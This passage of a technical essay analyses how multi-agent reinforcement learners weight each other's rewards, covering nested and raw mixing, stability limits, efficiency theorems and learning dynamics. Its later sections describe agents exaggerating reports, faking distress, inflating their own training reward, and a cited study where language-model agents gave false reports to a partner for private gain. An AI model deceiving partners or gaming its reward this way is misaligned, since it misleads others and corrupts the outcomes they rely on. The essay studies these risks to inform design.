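Oddly, this means an agent gives less weight to the reward of a more generous partner. An agent with α = 0.5 has an effective weight of 1 on a selfish partner, 0.5 on a partner like itself, and 0.1 on a partner with α = 0.9. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it would cooperate with the selfish partner whatever that partner did, but would defect against either of the generous ones if they cooperated. A designer who doesn't want care to depend on the partner's generosity should use additive weights.

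The two forms can still describe the same preferences if the designer converts between them correctly. Dividing each agent's shaped reward by its own 1 − α turns the shares into additive weights, and the weight on agent 2 becomes the expression above. Bergstrom works out in general which transformations of interdependent utilities leave everyone's preferences unchanged.

### Groups of equals

With three or more agents, nesting changes preferences even under additive weights. Suppose that n agents all put a weight w on one another. Let U be the sum of their shaped rewards and R the sum of their raw rewards. Each agent's equation is

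u_i = r_i + w(U − u_i), or (1 + w) u_i = r_i + wU.

Adding up all n equations gives (1 + w)U = R + nwU, so U = R/(1 − (n − 1)w). Putting this back into agent i's equation gives

(1 + w) u_i = r_i + [w/(1 − (n − 1)w)] R.

Another agent's raw reward enters only through R, while agent i's own enters through R and once more by itself. Dividing the first weight by the second gives the effective weight:

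w/(1 − (n − 2)w).

For two agents, this equals w. The table compares it with raw mixing and gives the corresponding figures for shares, where each agent divides α equally among the others.

| Agents | w = 0.3, raw | w = 0.3, nested | α = 0.5, raw | α = 0.5, nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.30 | no stable solution | 0.25 | 0.20 |

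Nesting strengthens care under additive weights and weakens it under shares. A designer who introduces nesting and switches forms in the same experiment could easily misread the result.

As w approaches the stability limit of 1/(n − 1), the effective weight approaches 1, so each agent comes to value every other agent's raw reward almost as much as its own. In the solution for u_i, the weight on an agent's own raw reward exceeds its weight on anyone else's by 1/(1 + w), which is 0.77 at w = 0.3. That gap stays roughly constant while both weights grow without limit. With weights of 100.77 and 100, for example, an agent would value its own apples only 0.77% more than anyone else's.

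A smaller weight is therefore enough to make agents cooperate, but the designer has less room for error. In the earlier game, where cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the others' by 3 in total, raw mixing needs a weight above one third for any number of agents. Nested mixing reaches an effective weight of one third when w = 1/(n + 1). The weight must therefore lie between 0.33 and 1 with two agents, and between 0.091 and 0.111 with ten. Slightly below the ten-agent range, the agents defect, and slightly above it, their shaped rewards have no stable solution.

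### Extra weight from network position

In an uneven network, nesting favours agents that many others care about. Suppose four outer agents are each linked to a central agent, forming a star. Each outer agent and the centre put the same weight w on each other, and the outer agents put no weight on one another. Raw mixing leaves these weights unchanged, while nested mixing produces the following effective weights.

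| w | Outer agent on the centre | Outer agent on another outer agent | Centre on an outer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 0.45 | 1.15 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Just below 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The centre gains because its reward reaches an outer agent both directly and through the other outer agents, who also care about the centre. Near the limit of 0.5, an outer agent would give up one apple for the centre to get slightly more than half an apple, although no weight in W exceeds one half. This is the double counting discussed earlier, and its size depends on which agents are connected to each other.

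Network researchers measure the same effect with Katz–Bonacich centrality, which adds up all the routes leading to a node and gives longer routes less weight. Golub uses a seven-node graph to show that two nodes with the same number of links can differ greatly in centrality if one is in a dense cluster and the other is in a thin tail, because many more long routes lead to the node in the cluster.

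Near the stability limit, the long routes dominate and each agent's own starting point stops mattering. All five agents in the star then rank outcomes by the same weighted sum, in which the centre's raw reward counts twice as much as anyone else's. The agents in the previous example weighted everyone equally because they all had the same position in the network.

Position also determines whether help must pass through an intermediary. Bourlès and colleagues model people who share income with those they care about. Suppose A has 70, B and C have nothing, A puts a weight of 0.5 on B, and B puts the same weight on C. If private utility is the logarithm of income, each giver stops when the recipient has half as much as the giver. Under raw mixing, A passes 30 to B, who passes 10 on to C, and they end up with 40, 20 and 10.

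Under nested mixing, A has an effective weight of 0.25 on C and can give C the 10 directly. If B can pass the money on, the final incomes are the same as under raw mixing. If B can't reach C, C ends up with nothing under raw mixing but still receives 10 under nested mixing. Bourlès and colleagues prove more generally that if people care only about one another's full utilities, every distribution of income has an equilibrium without intermediaries.

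### A theorem about efficient equilibria

Changing the weights changes which equilibria exist, but whether those equilibria are good is a separate question. An outcome is Pareto optimal, or efficient, if no other outcome would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal because both agents would be better off under mutual cooperation.

Ray and Vohra prove that every equilibrium is Pareto optimal in a class of games they call games of love and hate. In these games, an agent's utility depends only on its own action and on the other agents' utilities:

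u_i = f_i(x_i, u_others).

Other agents' actions, x_j, can affect agent i only through those agents' own utilities. The system must be coherent, and must remain so when the utilities of any subgroup are held fixed. Each agent's utility must vary continuously with the others' utilities. Care can be positive, negative or a mixture of both.

The proof begins with a lemma about feedback between utilities. When an agent's action changes its own utility, that alters the others' utilities, which in turn alter its own. Ray and Vohra show that in a coherent system the agent can ignore this feedback, because a change of action raises its utility exactly when it would with everyone else's utility held fixed. For example, suppose two agents have fixed weights and an action raises r_1 by 1 without changing r_2. Then u_1 would rise by 1 if u_2 were held fixed, and with feedback it rises by 1/(1 − w_12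 w_21), which is also positive in a coherent system.

The rest of the argument is simplest when all care is positive. Suppose that an equilibrium gives the utilities u*, and that some other set of actions would give every agent at least as much and one agent more. Switch everyone to those actions, but calculate the new utilities in rounds, starting from u*. In the first round, no agent's utility can rise above u*, because by the lemma no agent could gain from its new action while the others' utilities stayed at u*. Because care is positive, each later round lowers the utilities further or leaves them unchanged. Under coherence they cannot fall forever, so they settle on a solution no higher than u*. The new actions would then have both this solution and the better one we assumed, but under coherence they can have only one, so no such set of actions exists.

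If agents can be spiteful, a fall in one agent's utility can raise another's, so this argument no longer works. For two agents, Ray and Vohra plot each agent's utility as a function of the other's and show that the curves would have to cross twice. For larger groups, they remove one or more agents at a time, holding the removed agents' utilities fixed, until only one agent is left, which is why the subgroups must be coherent too. In their three-player counterexample, the whole group is coherent, but an equilibrium gives utilities of 0.95, 0.5 and about 0.26 when other actions would give all three players 1. When the first player's utility is fixed at 0.95, the remaining two have three possible solutions.

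Surprisingly, the theorem also rules out coordination failures, in which agents end up in the worse of two equilibria because everyone expects it. If all care is positive, one set of utilities is best for every agent, and every equilibrium gives them those utilities.

For fixed weights, though, the result reveals little about the value of care. If r_i depends only on agent i's own action, each agent does best by maximising r_i whatever the others do, just as a selfish agent would. The theorem is more informative when the others' utilities affect which action is best, as when a person works harder because friends are doing well.

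### Weaker conditions for the same result

*Affective interdependence and welfare* reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Its agents choose actions while taking one another's utilities as given, and at an equilibrium the utilities they assumed are correct. An agent that cares about a friend needs to know only how the friend is doing, and may not know that the friend's utility depends on someone else's.

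The agents' care must not reinforce every error in their beliefs about utilities. If those beliefs shift in any way from a correct set of utilities and the agents recalculate, at least one agent's utility must move less than the belief about it did, or in the opposite direction. For two agents with fixed weights, this means that the product of the weights must be below 1. Weights of 2 and −1 meet this condition, even though the agents' utilities would swing ever more widely if calculated in rounds. Ray and Vohra's limit on large utilities excludes that pair.

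Under this condition, *Affective interdependence and welfare* proves that every such equilibrium is Pareto optimal, even if some other combinations of actions have no finite solution. The paper assumes continuous actions and utilities that change smoothly with them, whereas Ray and Vohra's theorem also covers discrete choices such as cooperating or defecting.

*Affective interdependence and welfare* also proves that each agent's equilibrium action is locally dominant, meaning that small changes in the others' actions give it no reason to change its own. The paper presents this as a sign of how unusual these games are. In most games that interest multi-agent learning researchers, an agent's best action depends heavily on what the others do.

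### Why Markov games fall outside the theorem

In a Markov game, an agent's raw reward depends on the state and on everyone's actions. In Cleanup, for example, a player who cleans the river makes apples grow for the others, whatever happens to its own reward. The theorem does not hold when an agent's actions can directly affect others' rewards in this way.

The Prisoner's Dilemma with mutual nested weights of 0.2 is a counterexample. The product of the weights is 0.04, so the rewards are coherent. Against a defector, the numerator of an agent's shaped reward is 1.2 if it defects and 1 if it cooperates. Against a cooperator, it is 5 if the agent defects and 3.6 if it cooperates. Both agents therefore defect and get shaped rewards of 1.25 each, though mutual cooperation would have given them 3.75 each.

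In the Stag Hunt, mutual foraging remains an equilibrium at every coherent weight if a forager earns 1 whatever its partner does. Switching to hunting alone lowers the hunter's reward without raising its partner's, so neither agent has a reason to switch, even with a larger weight on the other's reward.

Ray and Vohra show that one can rewrite the Prisoner's Dilemma so that each player's payoff formally depends on the other's payoff instead of the other's action, but the rewritten game must violate either coherence or continuity. In one example, each player's utility jumps when the other's passes a certain level.

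Gifts create the same difficulty, because a gift changes the recipient's income directly. Suppose two donors each have 10 and put a weight of 0.5 on a third person who has nothing, with logarithmic utility as before. In equilibrium each gives 2, leaving incomes of 8, 8 and 4. All three would be better off if both donors gave 3, but each would rather the other gave the extra 1. Bourlès and colleagues find that equilibria in their model are typically inefficient for this kind of reason.

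Agents that care about each other can divide resources badly even when they can't give gifts. *Affective interdependence and welfare* considers a couple who each start with one unit of spaghetti and can trade it for money. If Romeo puts a weight of 2 on Juliet's utility and she puts a weight of 0.25 on his, each eats one unit at market equilibrium, which gives Romeo a utility of 6 and Juliet 2.5. If Romeo ate 0.29 units and Juliet 1.71, their utilities would rise to about 6.3 and 2.9. The product of their weights is only 0.5, but Romeo can't give Juliet his spaghetti through the market. Agents that can pick apples from a shared orchard but can't pass them on face a similar problem.

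Efficiency in such games depends on how much the agents care about each other and on what they can do. In *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (2025), traders reach efficient results only if they are altruistic enough. When buyers value the goods differently, there can always be equilibria that exclude the buyers who value the goods least.

Golub's work on network games shows how far a stable system can be from the best outcome. Each agent chooses how much effort to make, and its neighbours' efforts make its own more productive. The equilibrium efforts are (I − M)⁻¹b, where b reflects how productive each agent is alone. This formula has the same form as the solution for nested rewards, but M connects actions instead of utilities. If costs are equal and the connections are symmetric and non-negative, the best possible total payoff can exceed the equilibrium total by up to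 22.5% when M's spectral radius is 0.3. At 0.45, the best total can be three times the equilibrium total.

Agents that act only for others can also reach bad outcomes. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) studies Berge equilibria, in which each player's partners jointly do the best they can for that player. It proves that no set of rules for the game can guarantee even that the players will avoid an outcome when they would all prefer another.

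### Efficient for whom

Even when every equilibrium is efficient in shaped rewards, some may be inefficient in raw rewards, meaning another outcome would give one agent more raw reward and no agent less.

Ray and Vohra's example with two spiteful agents shows how. Each puts a weight of −0.5 on the other's utility, and each can earn a raw reward of up to 1.5 by choosing its best action. Suppose agent 2 chooses badly and earns only 1.125. The shaped rewards are then 1.25 for agent 1 and 0.5 for agent 2. If agent 2 chose well, both raw rewards would be 1.5 and both shaped rewards would be 1. Agent 1 would lose 0.25, so the original outcome counts as efficient, even though agent 2's mistake has brought agent 1 no raw reward at all. (At equilibrium agent 2 would choose well, but a designer who selected joint policies by their shaped rewards might keep the mistake.)

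In a coherent system without negative weights, any outcome that is efficient in shaped rewards is also efficient in raw rewards. If a change raises one agent's raw reward and lowers nobody's, it also raises that agent's shaped reward and can't lower anyone else's.

An outcome can be efficient in raw rewards but not in shaped rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome with raw rewards of 5 and 0 is efficient because every other outcome gives the defector less. With mutual weights of 0.7, however, both agents would have a higher shaped reward under mutual cooperation. With shares of 0.5, the unequal outcome is efficient in shaped rewards and is also an equilibrium, although the group earns 5 instead of the 6 it would earn from mutual cooperation, and the defector gets all of it.

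## Nested care in agents that learn

Solving all the equations at once takes a program that knows every weight and every raw reward. Agents that learn separately can instead use the shaped rewards the others had one step earlier:

u_t = r_t + W u_(t−1).

This is the earlier calculation in rounds, except that each round now takes a full step of the game and the raw rewards change in the meantime. The conclusions about echoes and discounting come from the formula, not from experiments.

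### Echoes of earlier rewards

Suppose two agents have weights of 0.5 on each other, and agent 1 picks an apple worth 1 at step 0. Nothing else happens.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's shaped reward | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Agent 2's shaped reward | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

Over time the rewards add up to 1.33 and 0.67, the same as when the equations are solved at once, but most of them arrive late. If agent 2 turns left at step 1, its 0.5 for the apple arrives with that turn, and the learning algorithm will credit the turn for it until enough other experience shows that turning left has no such effect.

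Stronger care makes the echoes last longer. They fall below 1% of the original reward after 7 steps with mutual weights of 0.5, after 44 steps with 0.9, and after 459 with 0.99. If the agents' raw rewards vary independently from step to step and have equal variance, the variance of a shaped reward is 1/(1 − w²) times that of a raw reward. With weights of 0.9, only 19% of the variance in an agent's shaped reward then comes from its own raw reward at the current step.

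Because of the delay, the same actions in the same state can also bring different rewards, depending on what happened earlier. This breaks the standard assumption that the present state and actions determine the reward. In principle it doesn't change which action is best, because no present action can alter the inherited part, W u_(t−1), but it makes returns harder to predict. Adding the previous shaped rewards to each agent's observations would help. Hughes and colleagues do something similar by letting agents see every player's running total of rewards, though past rewards fade from those totals at a fixed rate that doesn't depend on the social weights.

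Echoes also stop when an episode ends. If an episode of Escape Room ends as soon as the others leave, the lever-pullers never receive their share of the 10 points, which would arrive one step later, so no weight on the others would make pulling the lever worthwhile. A designer can avoid this by adding the remaining echoes to the final step's rewards, or by running several rounds of the calculation within each step.

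### When discounting hides growth

Let R be the agents' discounted returns in raw rewards and U their discounted returns in shaped rewards. Multiplying the equation for step t by γ^t and adding up all the steps gives

U = R + γWU.

This is the equation for nested mixing with γW in place of W. The returns are therefore finite for every pattern of raw rewards if γ times the spectral radius of W is below 1. Each link in a chain of care is also multiplied by γ, so with two agents, agent 1's effective weight on agent 2 is γw_12.

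The discounted condition is slightly easier to meet than the original one, which creates a trap. With γ = 0.99 and mutual weights of 1.005, γ times the spectral radius is 0.995, so the returns are finite. If both agents earn a raw reward of 1 at every step, each has a return of about 19,800 from the start of the game. But their shaped rewards are about 10 at the tenth step, 129 at the hundredth and 29,100 at the thousandth, and they never stop growing. (Solving the equations at once would give each agent −200 per step.)

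The agents' preferences are still sensible here, since each counts its partner's raw reward 0.995 times as much as its own, but learning is difficult. Many algorithms use a critic, a network that predicts the return from each position an agent reaches, and the critic has to be accurate throughout the game. After a thousand steps, the return it must predict has risen to about 5.8 million. A short trial could easily miss this problem, which would then appear when the designer lengthened the episodes.

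A lower discount factor can hide faster growth in the shaped rewards. At γ = 0.9, mutual weights of 1.1 make these rewards grow by about 10% per step, but returns remain finite.

### A loop through the critic

The look-ahead that Mohamed and colleagues add to their self-referenced rewards contains a related loop, this time inside a single agent. Agent i judges how well agent j is doing by

x_ij = e_ij + cγV_i(o_j′), with c = (1 − γ)/(1 − d).

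Here e_ij is the running total of j's estimated rewards, d is the constant that makes older rewards fade, and V_i(o_j′) is the value i's own critic gives to j's next position. The factor c scales the critic's value down to match the running total. The critic learns from i's shaped reward, which includes the social term, so the social term affects its own later values.

The strength of this loop can be derived from the formula. Suppose agent i adds w times the others' average x to its reward, and its critic's values are too high by 1 everywhere. Each shaped reward is then too high by wcγ. A return adds up these errors over all future steps, which multiplies them by 1/(1 − γ), so the critic's next target is too high by

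g = wγ/(1 − d).

Each time the critic is fitted to its target, the error shrinks if g is below 1 and grows if g is above 1. Group size makes no difference, because the agent averages over the others, but a longer memory in the running total greatly lowers the limit on the weight. With γ = 0.99, the weight can be as high as 1.01 with no memory (d = 0), but must stay below about 0.05 with d = 0.95. If every agent earns 1 per step at d = 0.95, the shaped reward settles at 1.5 for a weight of 0.01, at 3.9 for 0.03 and at 200 for 0.05.

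Inequity aversion behaves differently because it compares positions, so an error that affects all positions equally cancels out. If the critic overrates good positions, aversion to being ahead counteracts the error by lowering the reward for occupying one, whereas aversion to being behind makes the error worse by lowering the reward for occupying a bad position. The settings that worked fit this pattern. In the five-agent Escape Room, the selected agents had a weight of 1 on being ahead and 0 on being behind, and they reached the best outcome in all eight runs even though the absolute value of g was at least 0.99.

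Mohamed and colleagues don't analyse whether the loop can diverge, and their results are ambiguous. When agents simply added the others' average, the look-ahead reduced the harvest in Cleanup by about 290 apples. In Commons Harvest, the weight chosen in tuning was the smallest one tried, and larger weights stopped the agents from harvesting. A diverging loop could cause these results, but Mohamed and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the look-ahead rewards an agent for benefits the others have not yet produced.

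Other failures probably have different causes. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the look-ahead's failure under a restricted view to the critic's inaccurate value estimates for partly observed positions. With nine agents in Commons Harvest, groups collapsed with or without the look-ahead.

The training algorithm also limits how far the critic can move in one update, which could hide a slow divergence in runs of 5 million steps. A direct test would use a critic trained only on raw rewards for the look-ahead. Mohamed and colleagues trained such a critic, but only in the version that adjusts each learning step. It lowered the group's return there, from 15.9 to 13.6 with five agents in Escape Room. This doesn't settle the question, because the ordinary critic in that version already contains no social preference.

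### How a safe system crosses the limit

Checking the weights before training does not guarantee a stable system, because the weights can change. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) lets evolution set the balance between individual and group reward, on the grounds that no designer can anticipate the best balance for every environment. In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (2023), agents learn how large a share of one another's rewards to hold, and one learns to clear waste because it then receives a share of the reward for the apples others collect.

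Under nested mixing, it matters what the weights are chosen to improve. Suppose two agents each earn 1, agent 2 has a weight of 0.5 on agent 1, and agent 1 can adjust its own weight, w, to raise its own shaped reward. That reward is

u_1 = (1 + w)/(1 − 0.5w),

which is 2 at w = 0.5, 4 at w = 1, 10 at w = 1.5 and 58 at w = 1.9. Agent 1 can therefore keep raising its training reward by moving towards the limit at w = 2, although neither agent earns any more apples. Choosing weights by the raw rewards they lead to removes this incentive.

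Weights that change over time can make rewards grow without limit, even if they pass the check at every step. Suppose agent 1's weight on agent 2 is 3, agent 2's weight on agent 1 is 0.2, and the two weights swap at each step. The spectral radius is always 0.77, but with delayed updates, some rewards are multiplied by 3 at every step. The stricter check on row totals prevents this. For example, if no row total exceeds 0.9, echoes shrink by at least 10% per step however the weights change.

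Adding an agent can also push a group over the limit. In the earlier example with equal weights of 0.3, a fifth agent raises the spectral radius from 0.9 to 1.2. Delayed rewards then grow by 20% per step, or about 9,000-fold in 50 steps, and discounting at 0.99 doesn't stop the growth. But a new agent creates new loops only if it cares about members of the group and they care about it. A designer can therefore add the agent with no weight on the others, which leaves the spectral radius unchanged, and give it weights after checking the enlarged matrix.

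Rescaling is harder to notice. Doubling an agent's raw reward leaves W unchanged, so it can't make a stable system unstable, but doubling its shaped reward before passing it on doubles the strength of every loop through that agent. With mutual weights of 0.8, the product of the weights rises from 0.64 to 1.28. Many training programs rescale rewards automatically, so under nested mixing an agent should pass on its shaped reward from before the rescaling.

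Under raw mixing, the same rescaling doesn't affect any other agent. Albarracin and colleagues multiplied an agent's weights on itself and on its partner by the same constant. The agent's preferences didn't change, and it only picked the better action more consistently.

### Rewards on different scales

Raw mixing has its own problem with scale, because the units of a reward are arbitrary. One company's delivery robot may get a reward of 1 per parcel and another's may get 100, yet both will learn the same routes. If the first robot puts a weight of 0.5 on the second robot's reward, it counts one of the second robot's parcels as much as 50 of its own. No one can tell from the rewards alone whether the second robot's parcels are more important.

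Scaling all agents' rewards equally doesn't change the weight that makes helping worthwhile, because the helper's loss and the others' gain scale together. Incentives of a fixed size don't scale with the rewards. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) studies a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, in which agents reward each other with tokens. A token must be worth at least 1 to make cooperation reliable, and at least 2 if all the payoffs double.

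In the DRIVE method, agents exchange reward differences. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours its reward, and each replies with its own average reward minus that figure. The first agent then deducts the largest shortfall from its training reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this swaps the payoffs of a lone defector and its victim, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does. DRIVE maintained cooperation while the scale of the rewards rose, decayed or fluctuated, apart from brief dips when all rewards came close to zero. Its guarantee covers only reward changes that apply equally to every agent.

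In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) test agents with different reward scales. In a ten-agent version of Harvest, five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. Inequity aversion penalised the low earners so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving. With a target SVO angle, low earners fired their beams specifically at high earners, because removing high earners from play for 25 steps narrowed the gap.

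Demir and colleagues instead rescale each agent's running total before comparing agents, so that 0 is the lowest value it has had so far and 1 is the highest. In one of their examples, two prisoners face the same dilemma, but one has a previous conviction that adds five years to every sentence. Before rescaling, this prisoner does worse by defecting against a cooperator (five years) than the other does by being betrayed (three years). After rescaling, both have the same payoffs: 1 for betraying a cooperator, 0.67 for mutual cooperation, 0.33 for mutual defection and 0 for being betrayed.

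With normalised totals, low earners no longer singled out high earners, and in the game Coins both types of agent learned to collect only their own coins. The successful version also gave agents different social weights and limited what they knew about distant agents, so normalisation may not fully explain these results. Normalisation also discards information about how much is at stake, since an agent choosing between two flavours of ice cream and one choosing between repair and destruction both get a scale from 0 to 1. And one unusually large reward can widen the observed range, which makes every later apple count for less.

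Agents that infer others' rewards from behaviour face the same difficulty, since behaviour reveals an agent's preferences but not the scale of its rewards. *EMOTE* (2023) reports that the rewards inferred by an earlier method, Sympathy, varied in size with the layout of the environment, which distorted the weight the other agent received. In one test, Sympathy failed to infer that being harmed was bad for the other agent. EMOTE avoids much of this by using the learner's own values as a reference, and its estimates were consistent, but it assumes that the other agent resembles the learner.

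### Exaggerated gains and distress

If agents under nested mixing report their own shaped rewards, they can gain by exaggerating. Suppose A puts a weight of 0.2 on B. A will give up an apple worth 1 only if B gains more than 5. If B triples its reports, A will give up the apple even when B's true gain is only 1.7.

Exaggeration can also destabilise the group. With mutual weights of 0.5, an agent that multiplies its reports by 5 raises the product of the weights from 0.25 to 1.25. If a central program solves the equations, it will put negative weights on both agents' raw rewards, and the exaggerating agent will be worse off.

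An agent will learn to exaggerate only if its reports are actions and honesty brings it less reward. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes such a setting with language models. One agent knew the value of every target on a map and reported on the targets to a second agent, which couldn't check the reports. Both were rewarded for joint performance and for individual advantage. Of 128 reports, 72 were false. The false ones steered the second agent towards targets with inflated values and left the valuable ones for the first. The reports were about targets rather than the agent's own welfare, but a nested group also combines private information with partly selfish rewards.

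Distress can be abused in the same way. In the experiments by Yoshida and Man, the Partner couldn't fake hunger, because a fixed network converted its energy into its expression. If it could choose its expression, a Partner with an energy of −0.2 could display −0.8. Because food counts for more when the need is greater, the Possessor would then value feeding it five times as much. If several Partners competed for food, each would have a reason to look hungrier than the others.

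An agent can gain influence by hiding how much it cares about others. Suppose each agent j puts the same weight, w_j, on every other agent's shaped reward. Solving the equations for three or more agents shows that each agent counts another agent j's raw reward in proportion to 1/(1 + w_j). If A and B have weights of 0.2 and C has a weight of 0.4, A counts C's raw reward 14% less than B's, because C's shaped reward passes less of C's own gains back to the group. C could remove this disadvantage by claiming a weight of 0.2, and A would favour C over B if C claimed a weight of 0.

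A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this standard to people who rate a model's answers, and defines a weaker one in which a person can gain at most a small, fixed amount by lying. A weighted sum of reported rewards meets neither standard, because an agent can always increase its influence by reporting larger numbers. Limiting reports to a range from −1 to 1 caps the influence of a lie, but agents then have a reason to report only −1 or 1, so their reports show which outcomes they favor but not how much is at stake for them.

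DRIVE is vulnerable too. Altmann and colleagues point out that an agent that ignores messages mostly hurts itself, but one that sends a false reply can impose an undeserved penalty on a cooperator, because the method acts on the largest shortfall anyone reports. Trading shares is safer here because it divides rewards the environment has actually given. Self-referenced rewards also need no reports, although an agent might still learn to stage events that an observer would see as harmful.

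### What each remedy gives up

| Remedy | What it secures | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing raw rewards | Finite rewards for any weights, without echoes | Care doesn't adjust when the others' care changes |
| Shares that sum to 1 | Finite rewards for any group size, even if the shares change | Generous agents' own rewards count for less |
| Limited depth | Finite rewards for any weights | No weight on agents further along the chain, and distorted preferences if weights are large |
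| Clipping | Rewards within fixed limits | Incentives disappear at the limits |
| Checking the spectral radius | Freedom to use any stable weights | Some program must know every weight and repeat the check after each change |

Raw mixing can reproduce the preferences of a stable nested system. The designer calculates the effective weights once, by inverting I − W, and trains the agents on raw rewards with those weights. Training then involves no loops or delays, and no agent has to report its shaped reward. The designer must recalculate the effective weights whenever an agent's weights change, which is practical if one designer controls the whole group.

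Albarracin and colleagues use raw mixing, and their formal objective allows a prosociality of 1, meaning complete devotion to the partner. Two such agents still have well-defined goals because the partner's payoff comes from a fixed table, unlike two wholly selfless agents under nested mixing. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) likewise weights only what it calls intrinsic rewards. It assumes that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards, which it presents as reasonable for familiar individuals.

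If agents must exchange shaped rewards, shares work well with clipping. Shares keep honest shaped rewards within the range of the raw rewards, so clipping reports to that range leaves honest ones unchanged while limiting what a liar can gain.

Clipping is much less useful when the weights themselves are too large, because it keeps the rewards finite but can leave the agents with no reason to act. If the pair with mutual weights of 1.005 has its shaped rewards capped at 10, and both agents earn 1 per step, they reach the cap at the tenth step. After that, the care term alone adds 10.05 to each agent's reward before clipping, so both shaped rewards stay at 10 even if neither agent ever picks another apple.

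Tejwani and colleagues limit the depth of nested care, which loses more of it when agents put more weight on each other. Stopping after two rounds of care captures 1.75 of a total weight of 2 if each agent's weights on the others add up to 0.5, but only 2.71 of 10 if they add up to 0.9.

Checking the spectral radius takes little computation even for hundreds of agents. A limit well below 1 is wise, because effective weights change quickly as the radius approaches 1. With non-negative weights and equal row totals, a limit of 0.8 keeps each agent's total weight on raw rewards at or below 5. If a group exceeds the limit, the designer can shrink all its weights by the same factor.

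No published experiment appears to compare raw and nested mixing directly in learning agents. The nearest comparisons also change something else. Moving from level 1 to level 2 in a Social MDP also improves an agent's predictions, and the look-ahead in self-referenced rewards adds information about the future. A fair test would need two versions. The first would use the same weight matrix in both designs to show how nesting changes the agents' preferences. The second would set raw mixing to the effective weights of the nested system, so that the preferences were the same and any difference in raw returns came from the delays and noise of learning.
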